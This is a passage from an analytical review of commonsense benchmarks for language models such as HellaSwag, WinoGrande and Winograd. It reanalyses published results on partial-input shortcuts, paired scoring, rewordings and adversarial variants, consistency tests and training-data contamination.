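| | Right without the scene (%) | Wrong without the scene (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the scene | 60 | 24 |
| Wrong with the scene | 2 | 15 |

The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. Qwen therefore scores 84% with the scene (60 + 24) and 62% without it (60 + 2). Chance is 25%, so Qwen can get most of its improvement over guessing from the endings alone.

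Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the scene plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag in its current state should not be used to evaluate commonsense. The first conclusion doesn't follow from answers staying the same when the scene is removed. Suppose a person gets 95% of the questions right after reading every scene carefully, and 62% right without the scenes by rejecting odd endings. Then at least 95 + 62 − 100 = 57% of the person's answers are right both times, and therefore unchanged, even though the person used every scene when it was available.

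A more informative figure is how often the scene corrects a choice that was wrong without it. Without the scene, Qwen chooses wrongly on 38% of the questions, and adding the scene corrects 24 of these 38 points, or 63%. The last column gives this share for several models, calculated from the published figures:

| Model and method | With scene (%) | Without scene (%) | Same choice (%) | Wrong choices corrected by the scene (%) |
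|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, log-likelihood | 46 | 37 | 71 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62 | 47 | 69 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84 | 62 | 71 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87 | 65 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 92 | 70 | 70 | 83 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86 | 50 | 50 | 82 |

Under log-likelihood scoring, Pythia and Qwen each make the same choice with and without the scene on 71% of questions. Pythia's repeated choices are often wrong, which suggests that the scene has little effect on it. Qwen's are mostly right, and most of its wrong choices become right when the scene is included.

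OLMo 2 scores about the same under both methods when the scene is included. Without the scene, its score drops 22 points when the evaluator scores the endings and 36 points when the model writes its answer. The 68% therefore depends on the method as well as on HellaSwag. OLMo may also perform poorly with an unusual prompt. Chizhov and colleagues cite a study in which its HellaSwag accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the instructions.

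### Same options, different questions

Keeping the options and changing the question tests more directly whether models ignore the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six datasets, including PIQA and Social IQA, for pairs of questions where the right answer to each is also a wrong option for the other. They gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". Each option is right once, as in the balanced argument test, so the options alone can't raise a score above 50%.

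Balepur and Rudinger found 820 such questions and tested 12 models on them. The models ranked almost the same as on the original datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. They conclude that cues in the options don't explain the models' ranks. The result is good evidence that no model depends on these cues much more than the others. It is weaker evidence of how much the cues raise all the scores, because the ranking would stay the same if every model gained about equally. PIQA's long options rarely recur, so probably few of the 820 questions come from PIQA.

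### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues also tried to repair HellaSwag. They removed questions with faulty scenes or endings, several good answers or large differences in length. They then removed every question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the scene. The remaining 1,525 questions, 15% of the original set, form GoldenSwag. Without the scenes, the small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag.

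This drop is partly a result of the selection, since the same models helped choose which questions to remove. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, the filtered set, so filtering had not removed the cues. They probably remained because people still wrote all the right endings and GPT wrote the wrong ones. WikiHow supplies 98% of GoldenSwag, and its longer endings give a classifier more text to work with.

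A score of 93% means that the options contain enough information to identify most of the right answers, but not that an ordinary model uses this information. For example, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the same Qwen3 model chose the right answer from the options alone only 23% of the time before fine-tuning, though this rose to 41% afterward. Chandak and colleagues note that a model doesn't necessarily use such cues when it can see the question.

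### Guessing the missing question

A model could also do well without the question by working out what the question probably was. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested this idea with four open models on HellaSwag, the school science questions of ARC, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompts included a few solved examples, which also lacked the question. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

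The researchers first tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They showed them each question with four empty options, or with the right answer in all four places, so that only having memorised the correct letter could help. The models scored barely higher than they would have by always choosing the most common letter, so exact memory of the letters is unlikely to explain their performance on the full questions.

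When the models judged each option separately, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they were comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one ending at a time, which fits the idea that the right endings there are recognisable by themselves.

Finally, the models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly, and on HellaSwag it worked better for three of the four models. The researchers examined 50 of Llama 2's correct ARC answers. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question the model had written, and 42% of these questions had the same meaning as the original. When Llama 2 chose wrongly, none of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

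Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high score without the question doesn't always come from shallow cues, though guessing the question explains only part of the score. The experiment shows that models can reconstruct a question when asked to, but not that they do so when they simply choose an option.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC. The researchers sorted 180 ARC reasoning texts from three models by strategy and found that the models recalled facts, rejected false statements, looked for patterns and guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one.

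Some answers did come from shallow cues. One question about exothermic reactions had the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini answered incorrectly, choosing the glass bottle as the odd one out. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although the reasoning texts here passed several checks for consistency with the choices.

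*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) measures this distinction. Three strong models, including GPT-5, see only the options, then choose an answer and guess the question. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only if they choose correctly but guess a different question. Requiring a different question reduced the share of suspect questions on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. The share of shortcuts was 23% on Social IQA, 31% on HellaSwag and 34% on GoldenSwag, so the repaired version of HellaSwag again did no better than the original.

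The Social IQA figure shows that Gopher's near-chance score didn't rule out cues in the options. However, some of what BenchMarker counts as shortcuts may be sound reasoning. A model can use everyday knowledge to reject three absurd endings even though it can hardly guess the exact scene that came before them.

If these shortcuts raised ordinary scores, models should score higher on the flagged questions than on the others when given the full question. Ten models averaged 74% on HellaSwag's flagged questions and 79% on the others. On PIQA the figures were 86% and 92%, and on Social IQA both were 80%. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the two groups aren't directly comparable because the unflagged group includes questions so easy that the models could reconstruct them from the options.

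### Removing the options instead

Evaluators can avoid cues in the options by giving the model only the question. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer and a second model check whether it matches the official one. *From Small to Large* (November 2026), a study of 12 models on four medical benchmarks, found that removing the options affected small models most. Their average gap to larger models from the same companies grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. The strongest models could also reconstruct about 25% of the questions from the options, which may reflect memory of the benchmarks as well as good guessing.

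The method suits questions with one specific answer. A HellaSwag scene can continue in many sensible ways, so a good ending may not match the official one. Winograd schemas are easier to convert because a model can name what "it" refers to without seeing a list. However, the sentence still contains both candidates.

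## How scores change when items are paired or reworded

Partial-input tests don't show whether a model uses the whole question when given all of it, so evaluators also make small changes to complete questions. The model's answer should change if the edit reverses the right answer, and stay the same if the edit only changes the wording.

### The paired score

The paired score is the share of groups of related items on which a model gets every item right. Yamakoshi and colleagues' strict score is one example, with pairs of twin sentences as the groups. *Back to Square One* recommends this kind of scoring for any test with closely related items. Each group receives the score of its worst item:

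$$\text{group score}=\min_j f(x_j)$$

Here *f*(*x*ⱼ) is 1 if the model gets item *j* right and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all pairs gives the paired score *g*.

A model can get both twins right, both wrong, or one of each. The twins have different answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has chosen the same candidate twice. Ordinary accuracy *s* gives such a pair half credit. If *h* is the share of these pairs, then

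$$s=g+\frac{h}{2},\qquad h=2(s-g)$$

The remaining share, 1 − *g* − *h*, consists of pairs with two wrong answers. Four imaginary models show what the paired score adds:

| Model | Single accuracy (%) | Paired score (%) | Same candidate twice (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the nearest noun | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always guesses | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Knows 40% of pairs, otherwise picks the nearest noun | 70 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
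| Knows 40% of pairs, otherwise guesses | 70 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

Single accuracy can't distinguish the first model from the second, or the third from the fourth.

The RoBERTa-large model that *Back to Square One* fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 89.71% on the original Winograd challenge. It got both twins right in 108 of 136 pairs, a paired score of 79.41%. In the other 28 pairs, or 2 × (89.71 − 79.41) = 20.6%, it chose the same candidate for both twins and so got only one right.

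On WinoGrande, the same model scored 71.49% on single sentences and 58.45% on pairs. It chose the same candidate for both sentences in 26% of pairs and got both wrong in 15%.

*Back to Square One* presents these drops of 10 and 13 points as a sign that ordinary scoring is too generous. But even scattered mistakes make a paired score lower than single accuracy, *s*. If errors on the two twins were independent, the paired score would be *s*², which is 80.5% for the original challenge and 51.1% for WinoGrande. The real score is about the same for the original challenge and higher for WinoGrande. The drops alone are therefore not evidence that the fine-tuned model ignored the changed word, although a paired score well below *s*² would be.

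Pairing also doesn't remove every shortcut. The WinoGrande pair about the weak and the strong climber has a cue that gives away the answer to both sentences, so a model using it gets full credit. On the original challenge, RoBERTa still got 40% of pairs right after the researchers deleted both candidates from the sentences.

Many WinoGrande questions have no twin because the filter removed it. RoBERTa's single accuracy was 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the 568 questions with twins, which implies about 84% on the rest. The researchers suspect that the unpaired questions contain more artefacts. Single accuracy on all of WinoGrande therefore depends heavily on questions that cannot be checked against a twin.

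### Winograd pairs without fine-tuning

*Back to Square One* also tested models before any fine-tuning. For masked models, comparing the two candidates is awkward when they have different numbers of tokens. If a model splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case", the evaluator has to hide two tokens for "suitcase" and only one for "trophy", which reveals the length of the answer. Hiding one token at a time doesn't help, because the model can easily predict "case" when "suit" is visible.

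The researchers avoided this by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the word that differs between the twins:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___.
- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the brown suitcase is too ___.

The model has to give "large" a higher probability than "small" in the first sentence and a lower one in the second. The researchers kept only pairs in which each of these words is a single token. The columns for the same word are calculated from the published scores:

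| Model | Original: single (%) | Original: paired (%) | Original: same word twice (%) | WinoGrande: single (%) | WinoGrande: paired (%) | WinoGrande: same word twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.4 | 23.9 | 75.0 | 55.6 | 12.5 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 12.5 | 84.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8 | 57.6 | 42.4 | 58.7 | 20.8 | 75.7 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

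RoBERTa-large chose the same word for both sentences in 84.7% of WinoGrande pairs. A random guesser would do so in half, so the results do not fit the label of random performance that *Back to Square One* gives them. Because the model usually repeated its answer when the sentence changed, its paired score was 12.5%, far below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 30% expected from independent errors.

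When RoBERTa's choice changed, it usually changed in the right direction. The percentages correspond to 144 pairs, of which RoBERTa got both sentences right in 18 and both wrong in 4. Random guessing would get at least 18 of those 22 pairs right about once in 460 attempts. On the original challenge, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge never got both sentences of a pair wrong.

A model that chooses the same word in both sentences may still have responded to the difference between them. In an invented example, a model gives "large" a probability of 0.10 and "small" 0.02 in the sentence about the trophy, and 0.06 and 0.05 in the one about the suitcase. It chooses "large" both times, but the odds in favour of "large" fall from 5 to 1.2. Yamakoshi and colleagues found this pattern in RoBERTa-large.

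### Whether fine-tuning supplied the ability

If these models solve hardly any pairs before fine-tuning and many afterwards, they may have learned the ability from fine-tuning. *Back to Square One* reaches this conclusion and argues that it is a problem, because no training set can contain all the facts people know about everyday things. For example, one WinoGrande training question asks whether a steel property or a wooden one was harder. That question might help a model with a Winograd sentence about a ball crashing through a table "because it was made of steel", but it would teach the model nothing about styrofoam.

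The researchers fine-tuned three models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande questions and measured the paired score, averaging three runs each time:

| Training questions | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) | ALBERT-xxlarge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 32.4 |
| 2,000 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 53.3 |
| 6,000 | 23.7 | 38.9 | 52.2 |
| 10,000 | 31.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
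| 16,000 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 64.2 |

ALBERT gained 33 points as its training set grew from 100 to 2,000 questions, but only 11 from the next 14,000. Two thousand questions can't cover many of the facts needed to answer new ones, so ALBERT more likely learned how to apply knowledge it already had. The researchers mention this possibility, but BERT's slow, steady gains fit their own explanation better.

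The comparison is harder to interpret because choosing between "large" and "small" for a named object is a different task from choosing what "it" refers to. To check the effect of format, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on each one, and it reached a paired score of 65.0% on the new format and 55.9% on the usual one. They conclude that the new format is, if anything, easier, so it can't explain the low scores without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning teaches a model to handle whatever format it is trained on, so this result is weak evidence of which format is easier for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

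The results on the original challenge are stronger evidence against the claim. In the same format and without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge got 48% and 58% of pairs right. After the researchers excluded sentences that people had marked as guessable, the models still got 42% and 55% right. *Back to Square One* gives these results less weight because the original challenge contains artefacts and the models may have seen its sentences in pretraining.

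WinoGrande probably understates what these models learned in pretraining, while the original challenge probably overstates it. WinoGrande's sentences are often less natural, as the researchers acknowledge, and its filter removed questions that were easy to answer from RoBERTa's vectors. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, also solved about half of Yamakoshi and colleagues' pairs, most of which came from WinoGrande.

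### Rewordings that leave the answer unchanged

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, changed details of Winograd sentences that mostly don't affect the answer. They switched the tense, changed the gender of the people, or replaced the candidates with synonyms. *WinoWhat* summarises the result as a lack of robustness to such changes. It also describes a test in which swapping the two candidates, where the sentence allows it, lowered accuracy.

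Changing the tense hardly alters what a reader needs to know, but substituting a synonym can alter it more. If "trophy" becomes "medal", the sentence about the suitcase describes a much less likely situation, and a model may score lower for that reason rather than because it depends on particular words.

*WinoWhat* rewords the sentences in the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank comes last. For example, an item about Robert waking at nine and Samuel at six could end "so the one who had less time to get ready for school was ___". Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers chose the best one for each sentence. They corrected 433 of the rewordings by hand.

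| Model | Original wording (%) | Reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 54 | 53 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 |

Every model scored lower on the reworded sentences, usually by about ten points. Guessing scores 50%, so Llama 2 70B's advantage over guessing shrank from 28 points to 20. The researchers take the lower scores as a sign that models use artefacts or memory instead of reasoning. But a check of two models' training data found too little overlap for memory to be the main explanation.

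However, the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. In the original version, the evaluator inserts each name into the blank and adds up the log-probabilities of the words that follow, which are the same for both names. In the reworded version, nothing follows the blank, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of the names themselves. "Robert" may then score higher because it is a more common name, or because the other name has more tokens and so a lower sum. The researchers regard the new scoring as a better measure of whether a model can identify what the blank refers to, and suggest that it may explain the drop.

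Scoring each name relative to its probability without the sentence would remove part of this problem. Twin sentences would also help, because a general preference for "Robert" affects both twins in the same way.

Differences in the items may also affect the scores. The researchers left 82 faulty questions out of the reworded set, some because the answer was too easy to guess. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 rewordings, and all three accepted 85 of them. They judged only whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the blank came last, so it isn't known whether people find the new sentences as easy as the old ones.

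One of *WinoWhat*'s baseline figures also looks doubtful. It measured 66% on WinoGrande for Gemma 2 27B, which is lower than its result for the smaller Gemma 2 9B and lower than the 83.7% Google reported for the 27B model.

The reworded scores are still useful for comparing models. From Llama 2 7B to 70B, accuracy rose by 9 points on the original sentences and by 12 on the reworded ones, so the larger model's advantage doesn't depend on the original wording. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose with size from 54% to 63% on the original sentences but stayed at 52% or 53% on the reworded ones.

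### Searching for a word that changes the answer

An evaluator can also search for a rewording that makes the model answer wrongly. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, did this with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four tasks. One was CommonsenseQA, which has five short answer options per question and draws on ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. For the argument task, they used Niven and Kao's balanced version.

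| Task | Chance (%) | Before the attack (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (balanced) | 50 | 83.1 | 47.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 43.5 | 15.7 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.5 | 30.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 73.8 | 53.6 |

A second model, trained further on a database of everyday facts, did no better. Branco and colleagues conclude that shortcuts affect the first three tasks more than CommonsenseQA.

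RoBERTa ended up below chance on three tasks because the program searches for the worst case. As with a group score, the model loses the point if it fails on any rewording the program tries. If a model were right on 99% of rewordings and its errors were independent, it would answer all 50 of 50 rewordings correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The attack shows that a harmful rewording often exists, but not how often an ordinary one would change the answer.

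Part of the difference between tasks may also come from how many words can be replaced. PIQA's options are whole sentences, while CommonsenseQA's are often single words.

Some replacements make the question less natural. In one science question, all four options began with "the ability to". The program changed one of the wrong options to "the capacity to follow directions", and RoBERTa switched its answer to that option. The meaning was the same, but the option now stood out from the other three.

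An earlier study, which Branco and colleagues cite, found that such programs may change a text's meaning and can introduce grammatical errors in up to 38% of cases. It recommended accepting only sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. Branco and colleagues used the same study's stricter setting for single words but lowered the sentence threshold to 0.9. Their results are good evidence that small changes can alter RoBERTa's answers, but some of the altered questions may have been harder for people as well.

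They also tested whether what RoBERTa learned from one task carried over to the others. After fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, it scored 68.7% on PIQA, compared with 79.5% when fine-tuned on PIQA. After fine-tuning on PIQA, it scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, but 23.0% on ARC-Challenge, slightly below chance. The first two results suggest that neither fine-tuned model relied only on cues in its own training set.

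On the balanced argument task, RoBERTa still scored 78.5% when Branco and colleagues removed the reason, leaving only the claim and the two statements. Balancing cancels cues in the statements alone, but a model can still pick the statement that better matches the claim. For example, the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google fits the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, regardless of the reason given.

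### New questions about the same scene

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *HellaSwag-Pro*. They created seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, half from HellaSwag and half from a Chinese counterpart they had built, and tested 41 models on the resulting 11,200 questions. In one original question, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it, and the correct ending is that she lifts it over her head.

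| Variant | What the model has to do | Right answer in the barbell example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Choose the ending after the scene and right ending are reworded | She hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reversal | Choose the scene that came before the ending | She walks to a barbell and grabs it |
| Cause | Choose the reason for the action | She is exercising |
| Order | Put the sentences in order | She walks, bends down, lifts |
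| Changed scene | Choose the ending after she decides not to lift | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Negation | Complete "The lady will not" | "swings and lands in her arms" |
| No right ending | Notice that she has postponed her workout | None of the other options |

Only the restatement is a rewording in the usual sense. The other six change the question about the scene or what happens in it.

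The researchers report accuracy on the originals, accuracy on the variants, and the share of original–variant pairs with both answers right:

| | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 | 73.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 51.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1 | 45.0 | 31.7 |

People did as well on the variants as on the originals. This control for difficulty covers only 50 original questions and their variants, but *WinoWhat* and the word-replacement study don't have one. Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't truly understand the commonsense knowledge in the original questions.

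The last column gives a way to check this. GPT-4o got 77% of variants right when it had answered the original correctly (69.3 out of 90.0), and 68% when it had answered the original wrongly. The gap should be larger if originals and variants mainly tested the same knowledge, so most errors on the variants seem to come from the new form of the question.

Accuracy by variant supports this. Models made very few errors on the restatements. Negation and changed scenes together accounted for more than half of the drop for almost every model. Average accuracy on negation was 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models were consistently choosing the wrong kind of ending.

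The scoring method probably contributed to this. For the open models, Li and colleagues compared the probability of each ending as a continuation of the text. A person reads "The lady will not" with four options as a request to find the one thing she wouldn't do. As ordinary text, however, "The lady will not stand and lift the weight" is far more likely than a sentence saying she will not swing and land in her own arms, because people seldom deny things that nobody would expect. A model can assign these probabilities and still correctly identify what she will do.

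A story is also unlikely to continue with "None of the above four options are suitable." The commercial models wrote their answers instead, so part of their advantage may come from this difference in method.

The open models averaged about 45% accuracy on the variants when the researchers compared probabilities, and 65% when the models saw three solved examples and wrote out their reasoning in English. When the models were asked for reasoning without examples, they averaged 38%. They could therefore handle many of these questions once they had seen what kind of answer was expected.

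Some variants also have official answers that make no sense, as HellaSwag itself does. In the changed scene, the woman decides not to lift the barbell, and the official answer is that she swings and lands in her own arms. This was a wrong ending to the original scene, and it makes no more sense here. The high human scores suggest that most variants are better than this one.

Qwen-Max, which generated the variants, was also tested on them and had the highest score on the Chinese ones, 84.8% compared with 82.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers checked all the variants by hand and kept fewer than half, but Qwen-Max may still have had some advantage because the phrasing was its own.

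### When a cue points to the wrong answer

When a scene is changed, its words are still associated with the old ending. Han, Fang and colleagues (2024) had earlier built a similar conflict into Winograd sentences by choosing new candidate answers so that the wrong one was more strongly associated with the rest of the sentence. *WinoWhat* reports that accuracy fell.

This design is useful because a shortcut and the correct reasoning lead to different answers. But people follow associations too, so the design also changes how hard the questions are for them. Studdiford and Lupyan's question about the soup misled both people and models, and GPT-5.2 answered more of the researchers' questions correctly than people did. So a wrong answer to a question like this doesn't distinguish models from people.

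### Consistency in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether they also succeed every time. It has 544 questions in text and images, such as one that involves counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with a first question and three close variants.

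The researchers tested 18 models several times on each question. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers counted a family of four question variants as solved only if the model was consistently right on all four across repeated tries. By this measure, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the model with 92.4%. The weakest models did far worse, and one had a consistent score 80 points below its best-case score.

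As with the paired score, part of this drop comes from requiring several answers to all be right. Each family has four questions with four tries each, which makes 16 answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The top models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

In every family, these five models also sometimes succeeded, so they didn't completely lack the abilities tested. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

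The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions makes failures more common than they would be in ordinary use. They kept a first question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd to people.

The exam also has few questions like those in commonsense benchmarks. Only four of its 136 families, or 16 questions, cover commonsense and physical reasoning, and two more families cover causes and hypothetical situations. Failing one of those four families would lower a model's score in that category by 25 points.

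## How exposure to test items raises scores

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. How misleading it makes a score depends on what the training text contains. Rewording a question removes any help a model gets from having seen its exact wording in training.

### Four kinds of exposure

One Winograd sentence reads "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." A model's training data might contain the sentence without its answer, the sentence with its answer, a paraphrase, or ordinary text about people failing to lift heavy things.

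A copy of a test item that includes the answer is the clearest problem, because the model can recall the answer without working it out, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. A paraphrase that makes the answer plain can have the same effect. For a pronoun problem, a copy without the answer helps much less, since it is as ambiguous as the test item. Ordinary text about heavy things isn't contamination, because models have to learn everyday knowledge from somewhere, and the test is meant to measure whether they can apply it to cases like the man and his son.

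*DCR* (2025) uses a similar scale, from texts on the same subject, to papers that discuss the benchmark, to test items with their labels. According to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), test items get into web text because benchmarks take questions from websites, other quizzes reuse them, and papers and blogs quote them. In most of the matches it found, the question and answer appeared together.

HellaSwag answers can enter training data even if nobody copies the benchmark, because the WikiHow articles used to build it contain both the scenes and the right endings. *Gaperon* (2025) found gaps of up to 15 points between the WikiHow and video questions in stronger models. Exposure to WikiHow could explain these gaps, but the video questions also differ in length and quality.

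### Measuring exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. The sentence about the man has 11 words and therefore seven runs of five consecutive words. Its overlap with another text is the share of these runs that the text contains. The other texts in this table are invented, apart from the twin sentence:

| Training text | Shared runs | Overlap (%) | Reveals the answer |
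|---|---|---|---|
| The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy. | 7 of 7 | 100 | No |
| The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak. | 6 of 7 | 86 | No |
| The man couldn't lift his son because his son was so heavy. | 3 of 7 | 43 | Yes |
| The boy weighed too much for his father to pick up. | 0 of 7 | 0 | Yes |
| She couldn't lift the box because it was so heavy. | 0 of 7 | 0 | No, but gives the knowledge |

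The twin sentence, which has the opposite answer, overlaps with the test sentence twice as much as the sentence that states the right answer does. Developers often search for runs of 13 words to avoid chance matches. The test sentence has fewer than 13 words, so such a search misses even an exact copy unless it uses shorter runs for short items.

When the training data aren't available, evaluators can compare the probabilities a model gives to an original item and to altered versions. A much higher probability for the original suggests that the model has seen it, though the original may just be the more natural sentence. A related measure, Min-K%++, compares each of the least expected words in a text with the other words the model could have predicted.

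*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested whether such measures can correct a contaminated score. In simulations with WinoGrande at the highest level of random contamination, the uncorrected score was typically off by 4.6 points. Min-K%++ reduced the error to 3.1 points, and a correction that used another model to predict which answers would be right reduced it to 1.5. When the contamination affected hard items, the error was 14.0 points without correction, 12.7 with Min-K%++ and 7.9 with the prediction-based correction, so no method came close to the true score.

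Evaluators can also compare scores on old items with scores on items written after training. This works for any model, but only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones.

### Matches for Winograd sentences

In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched for looser matches than whole copies. They split each test sentence into its two main predicates, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy". A training sentence counted as a match if it contained both, in the same order and within ten words of each other. They then ranked the matches with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives more weight to rare words and less to long texts.

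They tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on other pronoun problems. DPR is a set of such problems written by undergraduates.

| Test | Model | Items with a match (%) | Items without (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | BERT | 79.2 (53 items) | 69.5 (220) | 9.7 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | RoBERTa | 91.7 (252) | 85.7 (21) | 6.0 |
| DPR | BERT | 86.9 (246) | 83.9 (318) | 3.0 |
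| DPR | RoBERTa | 94.1 (306) | 91.8 (258) | 2.3 |
| WinoGrande | BERT | 59.1 (220) | 53.7 (1,047) | 5.4 |
| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | 55.8 (317) | 50.6 (950) | 5.2 |

Emami and colleagues describe these differences as statistically significant, but the published counts don't support that. The largest difference, 9.7 points, has a standard error of about 7, and none of the six reaches twice its standard error. All six point in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect.

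Closer matches didn't reliably help more. For BERT on WinoGrande, the difference grew to 12.6 points when Emami and colleagues counted only fairly close matches, but for RoBERTa it fell to 0.8. On the original Winograd sentences, RoBERTa scored 2.6 points lower on the 236 items with the closest matches than on the others.

Many of these closest matches were exact copies. For example, one web page included the sentence about Paul and George, with both endings but no answer, as a way to "check if you're as intelligent as a human". Emami and colleagues argue that such copies don't help because they are ambiguous. "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is more useful, since "she" can only be Melissa. The argument is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak because only 37 items lacked such a close match.

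Emami and colleagues acknowledge that items with matches may also be easier because they describe common situations. People write about such situations more often, and a model may do better on them even without having seen a similar sentence. The researchers also collected over 60,000 new pronoun problems from Reddit comments, a source outside the pretraining data of BERT and RoBERTa. On the test portion, BERT scored 67.9% and RoBERTa 76.6%, both well above chance, and scores differed little between items with and without matches.

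### WinoWhat's check for memorised items

*WinoWhat* looked for complete copies of the 1,267 WinoGrande validation questions in two public training sets. It found none in The Pile, the training set for the Pythia models. RedPajama, which stands in for the training data of the first Llama models, contained 22, each appearing once in an academic paper. The four Llama models did not score significantly better on these 22 questions (p-values from 0.054 to 0.267).

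A test on 22 questions can easily miss a moderate effect, but these copies make up only 1.7% of the set, which limits their effect on the total score. If a model would otherwise get 75% of them right, remembering every answer would raise its total score by 0.25 × 1.7, or about 0.4 points. Copies therefore can't explain the drop of about ten points when the researchers reworded the questions.

The original Winograd sentences are much more widespread. *WinoWhat* cites estimates that RedPajama contains 58.2% of them and The Pile about 30%. To see whether this matters for models with undisclosed training data, the researchers took 100 of these sentences and 100 from the WinoGrande test set, whose answers are private. They worked out the private answers by hand and reworded both samples. The averages below are calculated from the published scores of ten Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT models:

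| Questions | Original wording (%) | Reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation, public answers | 68.7 | 59.4 |
| WinoGrande test, private answers | 67.9 | 58.5 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 81.9 | 58.0 |

The two WinoGrande scores are nearly equal, so publishing the validation answers doesn't seem to have raised scores much. Rewording the Winograd sentences lowers the models' scores on them by 24 points and removes their whole advantage over the WinoGrande scores, as one would expect if the models had memorised the original wording.

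Part of the larger drop may come from how reworded sentences are scored, because the method favours candidates with fewer tokens. This affects Winograd candidates such as "the trophy" and "the brown suitcase" more than WinoGrande's, which are mostly single words. The Winograd sentences were also never filtered to remove easy items, which could explain the higher score with the original wording.

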